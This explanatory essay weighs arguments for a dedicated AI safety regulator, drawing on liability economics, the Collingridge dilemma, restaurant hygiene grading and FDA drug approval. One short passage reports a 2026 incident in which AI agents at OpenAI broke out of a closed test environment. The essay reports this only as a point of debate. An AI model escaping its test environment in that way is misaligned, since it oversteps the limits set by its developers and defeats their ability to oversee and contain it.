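# Should AI have its own safety regulator? The arguments for and against a dedicated regulatory regime

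## What a safety regime is, and when economists say one is needed

A safety regime is a standing legal arrangement for controlling an activity that can hurt people. It has four parts: a mandate, which is the purpose and powers a legislature sets in law; binding safety duties for firms in the industry; a body that applies those duties; and penalties for firms that breach them. Restaurants, drug makers, airlines and nuclear reactor operators each operate under one. Since the early 2020s, legislators in Europe and the United States have argued over whether AI developers should too, and have reached different conclusions.

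American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers. But a law can address AI without creating a safety regime. A statute against fake campaign videos, for example, does not create an inspectorate or give anyone the job of overseeing the technology. Chesterman (2025), in *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI*, distinguishes three meanings of "regulation". A safety regime is regulation in the narrowest sense, which covers binding obligations that a dedicated body applies. A wider sense includes other kinds of state influence, such as financial incentives, and the widest includes any social or economic pressure, including market forces.

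The enforcing body tends to get the least attention of the four parts, but a regime that looks complete on paper can still fail there. The Institute for Law & AI suggests asking whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to pursue violators, and whether the penalties deter. It notes that the certainty of punishment matters far more for deterrence than its severity. Large statutory fines therefore do little to deter violations if there are no inspectors.

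A country without a dedicated regime still has other ways to control the risk. One is self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules. Companies, industry associations and governments published many sets of voluntary AI principles from 2016 onwards, and Chesterman finds that virtually all those written since 2018 share the same six themes (human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy). Their writers put much less work into what the themes would require in practice. Self-regulation also sometimes depends on the threat of state regulation, since an industry may invest in it mainly because it fears that the state will otherwise impose harsher rules.

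Another is liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, which victims enforce through the courts. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes its two basic forms. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, however careful they were. Under the negligence rule, which is the dominant form, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. A firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But under the negligence rule, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the rule gives it no reason to do less of a risky activity.

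Sector regulators are agencies responsible for one field of use, such as medicine or aviation, whatever technology is used in it. They and the ordinary courts already deal with much of what people ask of AI. Chesterman points out that calls for accountability, non-discrimination and privacy mostly amount to demands that people who make or use AI obey existing laws. General-purpose systems are harder to regulate this way because, as Hadfield and Clark (2023) observe in *Regulatory Markets*, the engineers behind a large language model cannot anticipate, let alone test, all the uses to which others will put it. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool built on such a model but is poorly placed to judge the model itself. A danger that belongs to no particular field may have no sector regulator.

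### Two questions that people often run together

Two questions need separate answers: whether AI should have its own safety regime (the *existence question*) and what such a regime should cover, require and forbid (the *content question*).

Legislators can agree that AI needs a safety regime and disagree about what it should contain. One senator might want every frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) to receive official approval before release, while another thinks that would freeze the industry and prefers a yearly audit. A third might firmly believe that AI needs a regulator and still vote against both their bills. She opposes one because it relies on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply, and she expects the number to be obsolete within a year. She opposes the other because its preemption clause would override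 stricter state laws. Her voting record would be the same as that of a senator who wants no regulator at all.

Loose labels add to the confusion. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of two state laws that the media describe as landmark AI legislation. Colorado's law addresses bias in automated decisions and California's addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models, so their aims have almost nothing in common. Someone who thinks the Colorado law is a mistake could still support or oppose having a body oversee the most capable models.

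If nobody can design a regime that works, that is a reason against having one. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a rule no one can enforce may be worse than no rule, because it creates an illusion of oversight or burdens the firms that comply while others ignore it. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it oversees, raises a similar worry. The primer cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries are especially good at capturing their regulators. Frontier AI is such an industry. But these objections count against having any regime only if they hold for every version a competent drafter could produce, and most complaints about particular bills do not come close to that.

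### From disclosure to approval

The content question has a range of possible answers. From light to heavy, the main models are:

- Disclosure: a developer must publish its safety plans or test results, without having to meet any set standard.
- Registration: a developer must tell a public body who it is and which models it builds or sells.
- Incident reporting: a developer must notify the authorities, within a fixed time, when something goes seriously wrong.
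- Third-party audit: an independent examiner must check the developer's practices and report on whether they satisfy its duties.
- Government-licensed private evaluators: a developer must buy oversight from a private regulator that holds a government licence, an arrangement known as "regulatory markets".
- Approval before release, or approval regulation: a developer may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed the required tests and consented.

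Legislators can combine these. A transparency law, for instance, joins disclosure to incident reporting and sets no safety standard that developers must meet.

In the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose, the government decides what outcome it wants, which could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents in self-driving cars. Private companies apply for licences to act as regulators by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Firms in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, and the government audits the regulators. The proposal is meant to address two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and handing the job to industry standard-setters leaves value judgments to people voters cannot remove.

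Clark works at Anthropic, one of the developers that such a regime would cover. The obvious weakness is that a firm choosing its own regulator would want a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark would guard against this by having the government license and audit the regulators, and by setting rules to protect the integrity of the market. The state would then need less expertise, but officials would still have to be able to tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

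### Shavell's four conditions

Economists usually judge whether a safety regime is needed by comparing liability with ex ante regulation, meaning rules that firms must meet before any harm occurs. In the classic treatment, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School named four things that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

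Firms usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), assumes a regulator that knows how risks are spread across an industry but cannot tell which firm poses which risk. The best it can do is set one standard suited to the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm sets its own level of care based on what it knows about itself.

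It is not entirely clear how far this applies to AI. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, but they do not know everything. Hadfield and Clark treat the gap between what designers intend and how complex systems behave as central to the governance problem. Shavell extends his model to a related case, in which the regulator knows something about the general level of danger that firms do not. If firms underestimate the danger, liability performs worse, because they take precautions against the smaller risk they believe in. A body that received incident reports from every developer could well gain that kind of knowledge.

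Firms' limited ability to pay, by contrast, favours regulation. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so liability gives it no incentive to prevent harm beyond the value of its assets. Lawyers call a firm whose possible harm exceeds its assets "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether frontier AI developers fit the description. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, considered a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025 and would survive such a bill. The startups looked less able to pay. Anthropic then had annualised revenue of around $2 billion and a valuation of around $60 billion, and most of what such companies own is code, reputation and know-how, which creditors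 cannot easily sell. Revenues were climbing steeply, so these figures will date quickly, but a valuation is a poor guide to what a company could pay in the weeks after its product had caused a disaster.

Insurance does not currently fill this gap. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as invented facts or copyright violations. But the policies almost certainly exclude catastrophes involving war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm or the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any single claim. Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer owned by the developers, which would then have its own reasons to police them. This requirement would itself be an ex ante rule that someone would have to enforce.

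The chance of escaping suit matters for similar reasons. In Shavell's account, a firm may never face a claim because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. Health and environmental risks are the usual examples. For AI, the Institute for Law & AI lists cases involving foreign adversaries, anonymous users or autonomous systems, and diffuse harms for which no single defendant is responsible. In theory, courts can correct for this by raising damages. If a firm pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, Shavell's formula sets damages at four times the loss. But for a very large harm, the increased damages would exceed what the firm can pay.

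Administrative cost is the hardest of the four to judge. Liability costs money only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. But several estimates that Shavell cites suggest that lawsuits use up a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. An industry with few firms is also comparatively cheap to supervise.

Shavell concluded in 1984 that societies were broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and to regulate activities that threaten health or the environment on a larger scale. The same division suits AI fairly well. When a chatbot gives a business faulty code, the victim usually knows whom to sue and the developer can pay. The economic argument for a regime rests on rare and very large harms, where the firm could not pay or nobody could sue it.

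### A worked example

For example, suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would cut that chance to 1 in 2,000. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the damage, would fall from $100 million to $50 million. The precaution would therefore be worth $50 million to society, $20 million more than it costs.

Now suppose the developer has $10 billion in assets. It can't lose more than that, so the precaution cuts its expected liability only from $10 million to $5 million. The precaution costs $30 million, so the developer skips it.

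A regulator could order it to go ahead. But suppose the regulator misjudges the technology and orders a different precaution, which costs $80 million and provides the same $50 million benefit. Society then loses $30 million.

| Choice (all figures in $ million) | Cost of precaution | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
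| The $30 million precaution | 30 | 50 | 80 | 35 |
| The $80 million precaution | 80 | 50 | 130 | 85 |

In Shavell's model, the level of care that is best for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm. The firm instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that someone sues successfully and *y* is the firm's assets. The firm takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*.

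Liability alone would lead the developer to buy the $30 million precaution only if it had at least $60 billion to lose. If it added $20 billion of insurance to its own $10 billion, and the premium fully reflected the precaution, its saving would rise to $15 million, still less than the precaution's cost. Even a firm that could pay the whole $100 billion would skip the precaution if it had an even chance of escaping suit, because it would save only $25 million.

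In the same example, an agency that could issue only these two orders would have to choose the good one more than 60 per cent of the time to do better than leaving the firm alone, because the bad order loses more than the good one gains. The Harvard economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer built a model in which courts and regulators both make mistakes about which precautions are worthwhile. They found that regulation can help in some circumstances, and that the best arrangement depends partly on how competent each institution is. In their model, replacing lawsuits with regulation is efficient when the activity's benefit to society exceeds the expected harm from a careless firm.

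Shavell's main result was that using both regulation and liability is generally best. When firms also face liability, the regulator can set a lower standard, because the threat of being sued leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. This reduces the harm from the regulator's ignorance, since safer firms no longer have to meet a rule written for the average firm. The benefit disappears at the extremes. If firms are certain to be sued and able to pay in full, liability alone is enough. If their assets or the chance of a suit are small enough, liability adds nothing to the rule, and the regulator must again rely on its own judgement of how much care to demand.

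Shavell compared rules with lawsuits, and his conditions do not settle whether the rules should come from a new AI regulator or from existing agencies. Applying the conditions also requires a rough idea of the probabilities. The example assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, but there is no agreed figure for frontier AI.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to regulate a technology until its risks are known can make it harder to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can control a technology easily only while its harms are still unknown. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has taken up the dilemma in the American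 debate.

The usual example is the car. A British Royal Commission studied the dangers of motor vehicles in 1906, before they were common, and identified the dust they threw up as the main one. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, Chesterman notes, and by the time anyone worried about those emissions, economies were already organized around driving.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could reverse, rather than give up on control or rely on better forecasting. According to Genus and Stirling, that meant keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. An AI industry that runs on a handful of very costly models is close to the opposite of what he recommended.

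*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article from the mid-2010s, compared the dilemma with several decades of experience and found it real but often surmountable. When a technology does harm in a familiar way, as with exhaust fumes, regulators start late and then catch up, though this counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. Regulators have also coped when a small number of competent organisations run the dangerous equipment, because precautions can be built into the equipment and the routine. They have struggled with new kinds of harm, with risks that depend mainly on how people choose to use a technology, and with technologies defined so loosely that one name covers many different things. The article puts AI in the last group. Rules aimed at such a broad label tend to cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

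That verdict may be too pessimistic for frontier models. AI as a whole is a loose category, but the companies that train the largest systems look more like nuclear reactor operators, at least in that they are few and technically competent. A regime limited to these companies would avoid part of the targeting problem, but it would not address the fact that their products can end up almost anywhere.

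Both supporters and opponents of a dedicated regime can cite the dilemma. Opponents stress the early years, when regulators know so little that any rule is a guess, and a wrong one can push work elsewhere. Chesterman recalls that after the United States restricted stem cell research in 2001, its scientists fell behind their counterparts abroad. Supporters stress the later years, and some add the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. In its strict form, the principle requires whoever wants to proceed to prove that the activity is safe, much as approval regulation does. Its critics reply that precautions can also do harm, and the $80 million order in the example is one such precaution.

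If a legislature waits, judges will still decide AI cases, making law after the harm and in whatever order the cases arrive. Chesterman allows that deliberate inaction may give governments time to develop a strategy, provided they watch the market closely in the meantime. Disclosure and incident reporting rules suit that purpose because they are easy to reverse and produce some of the knowledge that is missing early on. But they address only the half of Collingridge's problem that concerns missing knowledge. An agency that can only read reports will know more when a dangerous model appears, but it will have no power to stop the release.

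## Restaurants: is AI really less regulated than a sandwich shop?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, argues that American law puts more rules on a sandwich shop than on a company that builds AI. Others have adapted the comparison. An AI safety researcher used a New York street vendor in the Times Union's *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025). Microsoft's president used milk, according to Dent's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk* (2026). The host of the Masters of Scale podcast told Tegmark that his sandwich analogy had made the issue real for her.

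Tegmark's sandwich comparison is harder to dismiss than a stronger claim he made to CNBC. MIT News quotes him as saying that all other American industries have some kind of safety standards, while AI is "completely unregulated right now". That claim is easy to refute, since plenty of existing law applies to AI companies.

### What a sandwich shop has to do

A sandwich shop in Los Angeles needs a health permit before it opens, and California requires someone who works there to have passed a food-safety exam. County inspectors then visit. In 1998, according to *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), inspectors started from 100 and took off a fixed number of points for each violation: five for food at the wrong temperature, five for badly washed utensils, three for evidence of cockroaches and two for a toilet that worked but was dirty.

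The restaurant then received a card for its window. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. For scores below 70, the card showed the number instead of a letter. The county closed any restaurant that scored under 60 twice in a row, or that had a severe problem such as an infestation. Restaurants averaged about two inspections a year, mostly at random times, and a customer complaint could prompt another. The department inspected everyone who sold food, including video rental shops that stocked packaged candy.

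New York's rules are similar. The Times Union commentary points out that a taco seller there needs a licence, a food-safety course and a health department inspection before serving anyone.

### The law that already covers AI companies

No American agency has a standing legal duty to inspect AI models in this way. But AI companies do have to obey the general law:

- Consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology is involved. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, alleging that the system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.
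- Product liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. How far courts will treat software as a product remains unsettled.
- Discrimination law. Employers may not discriminate by race or sex, whether a manager or a program screens the applicants. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, even if an algorithm made the decision.
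- Sector rules. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI software that diagnoses disease, and the federal road-safety agency makes companies report crashes involving self-driving systems.
- Copyright. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train AI. Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them.

California has gone further. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The taco commentary's complaint that a company could train a powerful model "without even writing a safety plan" was fair in June 2025 but is now out of date for those developers.

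This list doesn't really undermine Tegmark's comparison, because most of it applies to sandwich shops as well. A shop can't lie about its ingredients or refuse to hire women, and a customer it poisons can sue. Besides obeying these general laws, it must pass inspections.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between regulating AI's applications and regulating it as a technology. American law regulates the applications a fair amount but the technology very little, and the state laws that come closest to regulating the technology set no safety standard that a model must meet. A developer can train and release a general-purpose model without a permit or an inspection. Tegmark's claim is therefore true of safety rules that apply to the technology itself before any harm occurs, but false if "regulated" means subject to law.

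### What the comparison can prove

The comparison bears on whether a regulatory regime for AI should exist at all. If the small, familiar risk of a bad sandwich justifies permits, inspectors and closure orders, then anyone who wants to exempt a technology with much larger possible harms needs to explain why. Common replies include that technology usually does more good than harm and that governments regulate badly, but these would also justify exempting sandwich shops.

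Restaurants are inspected for reasons besides the size of the risk. Diners can't see into the kitchen, so a clean restaurant has trouble profiting from its cleanliness. Someone with food poisoning can rarely prove which meal caused it, and a small shop may have little money to pay damages. These are close to Shavell's reasons for preferring regulation to lawsuits, and they carry over fairly well to a catastrophic AI accident. But a restaurant inspector knows at least as much about refrigerator temperatures as the owner does, while no official knows a frontier model as well as its developer does.

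Food inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like and can deduct a set number of points for each failing. No equivalent list exists for frontier models, so the comparison with restaurants doesn't show what AI rules should contain. Even in Los Angeles's long-established system, inspectors could deduct up to 40 points for their overall impression of a restaurant until July 1997. An AI inspectorate would probably have to start with a good deal of similar judgement.

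Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", as Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. According to MIT News, that would make companies prove their products safe before release. Sandwich shops are regulated less strictly, because the health department approves the premises and checks them from time to time but does not run trials on each new sandwich. Taken literally, the comparison supports a permit and regular inspections for AI developers. This is much lighter than the regime Tegmark recommends, which needs its own defence.

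Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes debating Tegmark about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment. The two disagreed over whether rogue AI or human error was to blame, but agreed that corporate self-regulation won't work.

### Why there are no inspectors for AI

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, suggested in July 2026 on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that AI is lightly regulated mainly because it runs on computers. People feel that ideas and information should be free and can't do anything on their own, so regulating the movement of numbers inside a machine seems hopeless and overbearing. She likes some of this freedom herself, such as being able to publish a blog without a permit. But she argues that the intuition fails once calculations change the physical world.

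She tests it with a friend's thought experiment, in which companies breed new biological creatures that are already as capable as humans at many tasks. She suspects governments would not leave those companies alone, and asks why doing this on computers should be different.

Some of Grace's readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that banking now happens largely online and is still among the most heavily regulated parts of the economy. Grace had already made an exception for "things that involve money or Europe", and banking may not be much of a counterexample, because banks were regulated long before they had computers and the rules still applied when they moved online. A better counterexample, though harder to find, would be an activity that began on computers and faced strict safety rules early.

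The same reader preferred a simpler explanation, that AI is new. Many industries that governments now regulate heavily faced far fewer rules in the eighteenth century, and social media had existed for about 20 years before serious legislation began to pass. The creature example counts against this, because the creatures would also be new, but it rests on a guess about how governments would react. Another commenter blamed legislatures, saying they struggle to pass anything and know little about the internet. American politicians had also traditionally left software alone, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI being new from the effect of it being software.

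The two explanations lead to different predictions about when AI will get a regime. If AI lacks one only because it is new, it will probably get one eventually, possibly after the harm has occurred. If Grace is right, the timing depends on when people begin to see computation as something that acts on the world, which she thinks could happen soon. Neither explanation is a reason for AI to go without a regime.

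### Did the grades in the window work?

Restaurants have also given researchers an unusually good chance to measure whether a safety rule has any effect. Los Angeles had inspected its restaurants for many years before 1998, so the research measures what changed when diners could see the results, rather than the effect of inspection itself.

On three consecutive evenings in November 1997, a local CBS station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Just a month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and the ordinance took effect on 16 January 1998.

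Jin and Leslie found that compulsory grade cards raised hygiene scores by 4.4 points, or about 5 per cent, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Customers also responded to the cards. A restaurant's revenue had not varied with its score before, but compulsory posting raised it by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and cut it by about 1 per cent at those with a C.

After Los Angeles introduced grade cards, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors were overlooking a violation to spare the owner a B. Because higher scores did not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, they turned to hospital records for 1995 to 1999. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. Admissions for other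 digestive illnesses in Los Angeles rose by 2.9 per cent. Using a statistical model that included both comparisons, they estimated that compulsory cards reduced food-related admissions by about 20 per cent.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the study came out. Officials or commentators cited the reported fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Yet nobody re-examined that finding for nearly 15 years. Ho and colleagues had assumed it was right and were designing a randomised trial of grading for Seattle and King County when they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much that even a 20 per cent fall would be hard to detect.

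They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added reports of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must disclose by law. These reports capture many more cases. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, against 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases.

The longer records revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch, and it was fading when the grade cards appeared. Orange County, next door, did not grade its restaurants:

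| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy in those years. They found the same apparent effect there.

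They also found a flaw in the model. The comparison it was meant to make is called a triple difference:

effect = (Δ*F*<sub>LA</sub> − Δ*F*<sub>C</sub>) − (Δ*D*<sub>LA</sub> − Δ*D*<sub>C</sub>)

Here Δ*F* is the change in food-related admissions after 1998, Δ*D* is the change in other digestive admissions, both on a logarithmic scale, and *C* is the comparison area. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 in both places, or about 17 per cent. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere, so the effect is roughly zero. But the original model assumed that both kinds of admission followed a single trend outside Los Angeles. It averaged the fall and the rise there into a change of −0.05, which made it look as if little had happened in the neighbouring counties. On the same data, that model gives an effect of −0.28,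 an apparent fall of about a quarter.

After the flaw is fixed, a fall of about 18 per cent remains for compulsory cards in the 1995 to 1999 data if the comparison is with all of California, most of which escaped the outbreak. Including campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning, makes the fall smaller and no longer statistically significant.

In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie stood by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the decline was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spilled over into neighbouring counties.

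Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this spillover implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and admissions had been falling since 1994. Any spillover should also have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually, but the estimated effects were the same size across the region within the first quarter of 1998, when most Los Angeles restaurants had not yet received a card. When they added just two earlier years of data, northern California no longer looked like a fair comparison.

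The critics make the stronger case, but they have not shown that grading has no effect. They did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores or revenue, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper that sounder methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects on illness. However, Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable.

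Southern California's food did become safer in those years, and Ho and colleagues think a large part of the credit probably belongs to an egg safety programme that included salmonella testing, vaccination of hens and stricter procedures on farms. If so, controls at the source did more than letter grades in restaurant windows. That weakens the case for laws that rely mainly on disclosure, such as the state AI laws, because Los Angeles had been the standard example of disclosure working. However, an AI safety plan has more expert readers than a restaurant grade does.

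A safety regime can therefore be popular, widely copied and backed by a respected study without anyone knowing whether it prevents harm. Finding out would be harder for AI. Researchers could count hundreds of food-related hospital admissions a year in Los Angeles, but a rare AI catastrophe might not occur for decades, whether or not the regime meant to prevent it was working. Officials would have to judge the regime by audit results and incident reports, which can become unreliable, as the hygiene scores did when they bunched at 90.

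## Medicines: approval before sale, and whether it would suit AI

The "FDA for AI" that Tegmark wants is named after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, set out an early version of the idea in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He wanted a federal agency to approve the most complex and dangerous algorithms only after their makers had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use. The AI Now Institute, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), quotes his reason for choosing this model, which is that complex drugs are much like "black-box algorithms", whose effects people can observe without understanding what causes them.

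Requiring approval before sale would be the strictest kind of regime, at the opposite end of the range from disclosure. The FDA has run one for medicines for most of a century, so there is a good deal of evidence about its benefits and drawbacks.

### How the FDA gained a veto

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could inspect drugs already on sale and remove mislabelled ones, but companies did not need permission to start selling a drug.

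In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had been taking safely as a tablet or powder. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require a test. The company sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

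The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It had the power to seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

Congress had been arguing over a new drug law for years, and the deaths hastened it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, the FDA had until then been mainly a policing agency that confiscated adulterated drugs, and it now spent more and more of its time evaluating new ones. But if the FDA did not block a drug within 60 days, the company could sell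 it.

In 1960, in her first month as an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. The drug was already on sale in dozens of countries. Kelsey knew of reports that it damaged nerves and thought the company's safety evidence inadequate, so she refused to approve it. According to Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, the company's representatives visited her dozens of times, and both they and some of her colleagues called her unreasonable. Reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe in 1961.

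Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The United States had 17 known cases because the company had given the drug to about 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. About 20,000 Americans took it in what was effectively an unregulated trial.

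Both houses of Congress then voted unanimously for the 1962 amendments, whose Senate sponsor, Estes Kefauver, had started out investigating drug prices. Companies could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had not objected to it. They had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, using well-controlled clinical studies, and had to report serious side effects after it went on sale. People in trials had to give informed consent, and the FDA gained the power to set manufacturing standards and inspect factories regularly.

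Thalidomide is a better argument for the 1938 law than for the 1962 one. A reviewer used the 1938 law's safety requirement to keep the drug off the American market. The biggest addition in 1962 was proof of effectiveness, and thalidomide might well have passed that test, since it did work as a sedative. The distinction matters because economists' complaints about the FDA are mostly about what Congress added in 1962.

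### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a potential drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the results and its plans for human trials to the FDA, which has 30 days to review them and can order a "clinical hold" if the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. Holds are rare. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes three phases of trials before approval:

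| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and find rarer side effects | 25–30% |

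Multiplying the last column gives a survival rate of 6 or 7 per cent for drugs that start human trials.

The company then files an application with all its data, including results from trials abroad. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, then another 6 to 10 months to reach a decision, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. If the questions are hard, the agency may ask a committee of outside experts. When the FDA approves a drug, it also settles the label's wording, which tells doctors what the drug is for and how to use it.

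The review takes up little of the total time. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case, puts the work before human trials at 3 to 6 years, the trials at 6 to 7 years, and the review at 6 to 12 months.

The FDA continues to oversee drugs after approving them, because trials are too small to reveal every problem. Companies must send in regular safety updates, and the agency can order further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market. But it has less leverage over a company once sales have begun. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

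### Why a veto makes firms gather evidence

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell argue that the two halves of approval regulation, required tests and a veto, strengthen each other. Firms tend to do the minimum when tests are the only requirement, and a veto alone, as in a simple licensing scheme, keeps some firms out but produces little information about the product.

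Suppose a company thinks its new drug has a 70 per cent chance of working and could sell it profitably on that basis. A further trial would cost $100 million. Good results would add little to sales, and bad results would end them, so the company has no reason to run the trial. If a regulator refuses to approve the drug without strong evidence, the company can earn money from it only by running the trial.

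The veto also affects how firms behave over many years. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so even a rich company depends on a stream of future approvals. A regulator that trusts the company may approve its drugs sooner. Fines influence firms much less, and the AI Now Institute observes that large technology companies treat them as a routine expense.

There is some direct evidence that the market did not produce this information on its own. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Outside reviewers found only 12 per cent of them effective for everything their makers claimed. After further analysis and many court cases, the FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs from those years did not work, including some that doctors had been prescribing for two decades.

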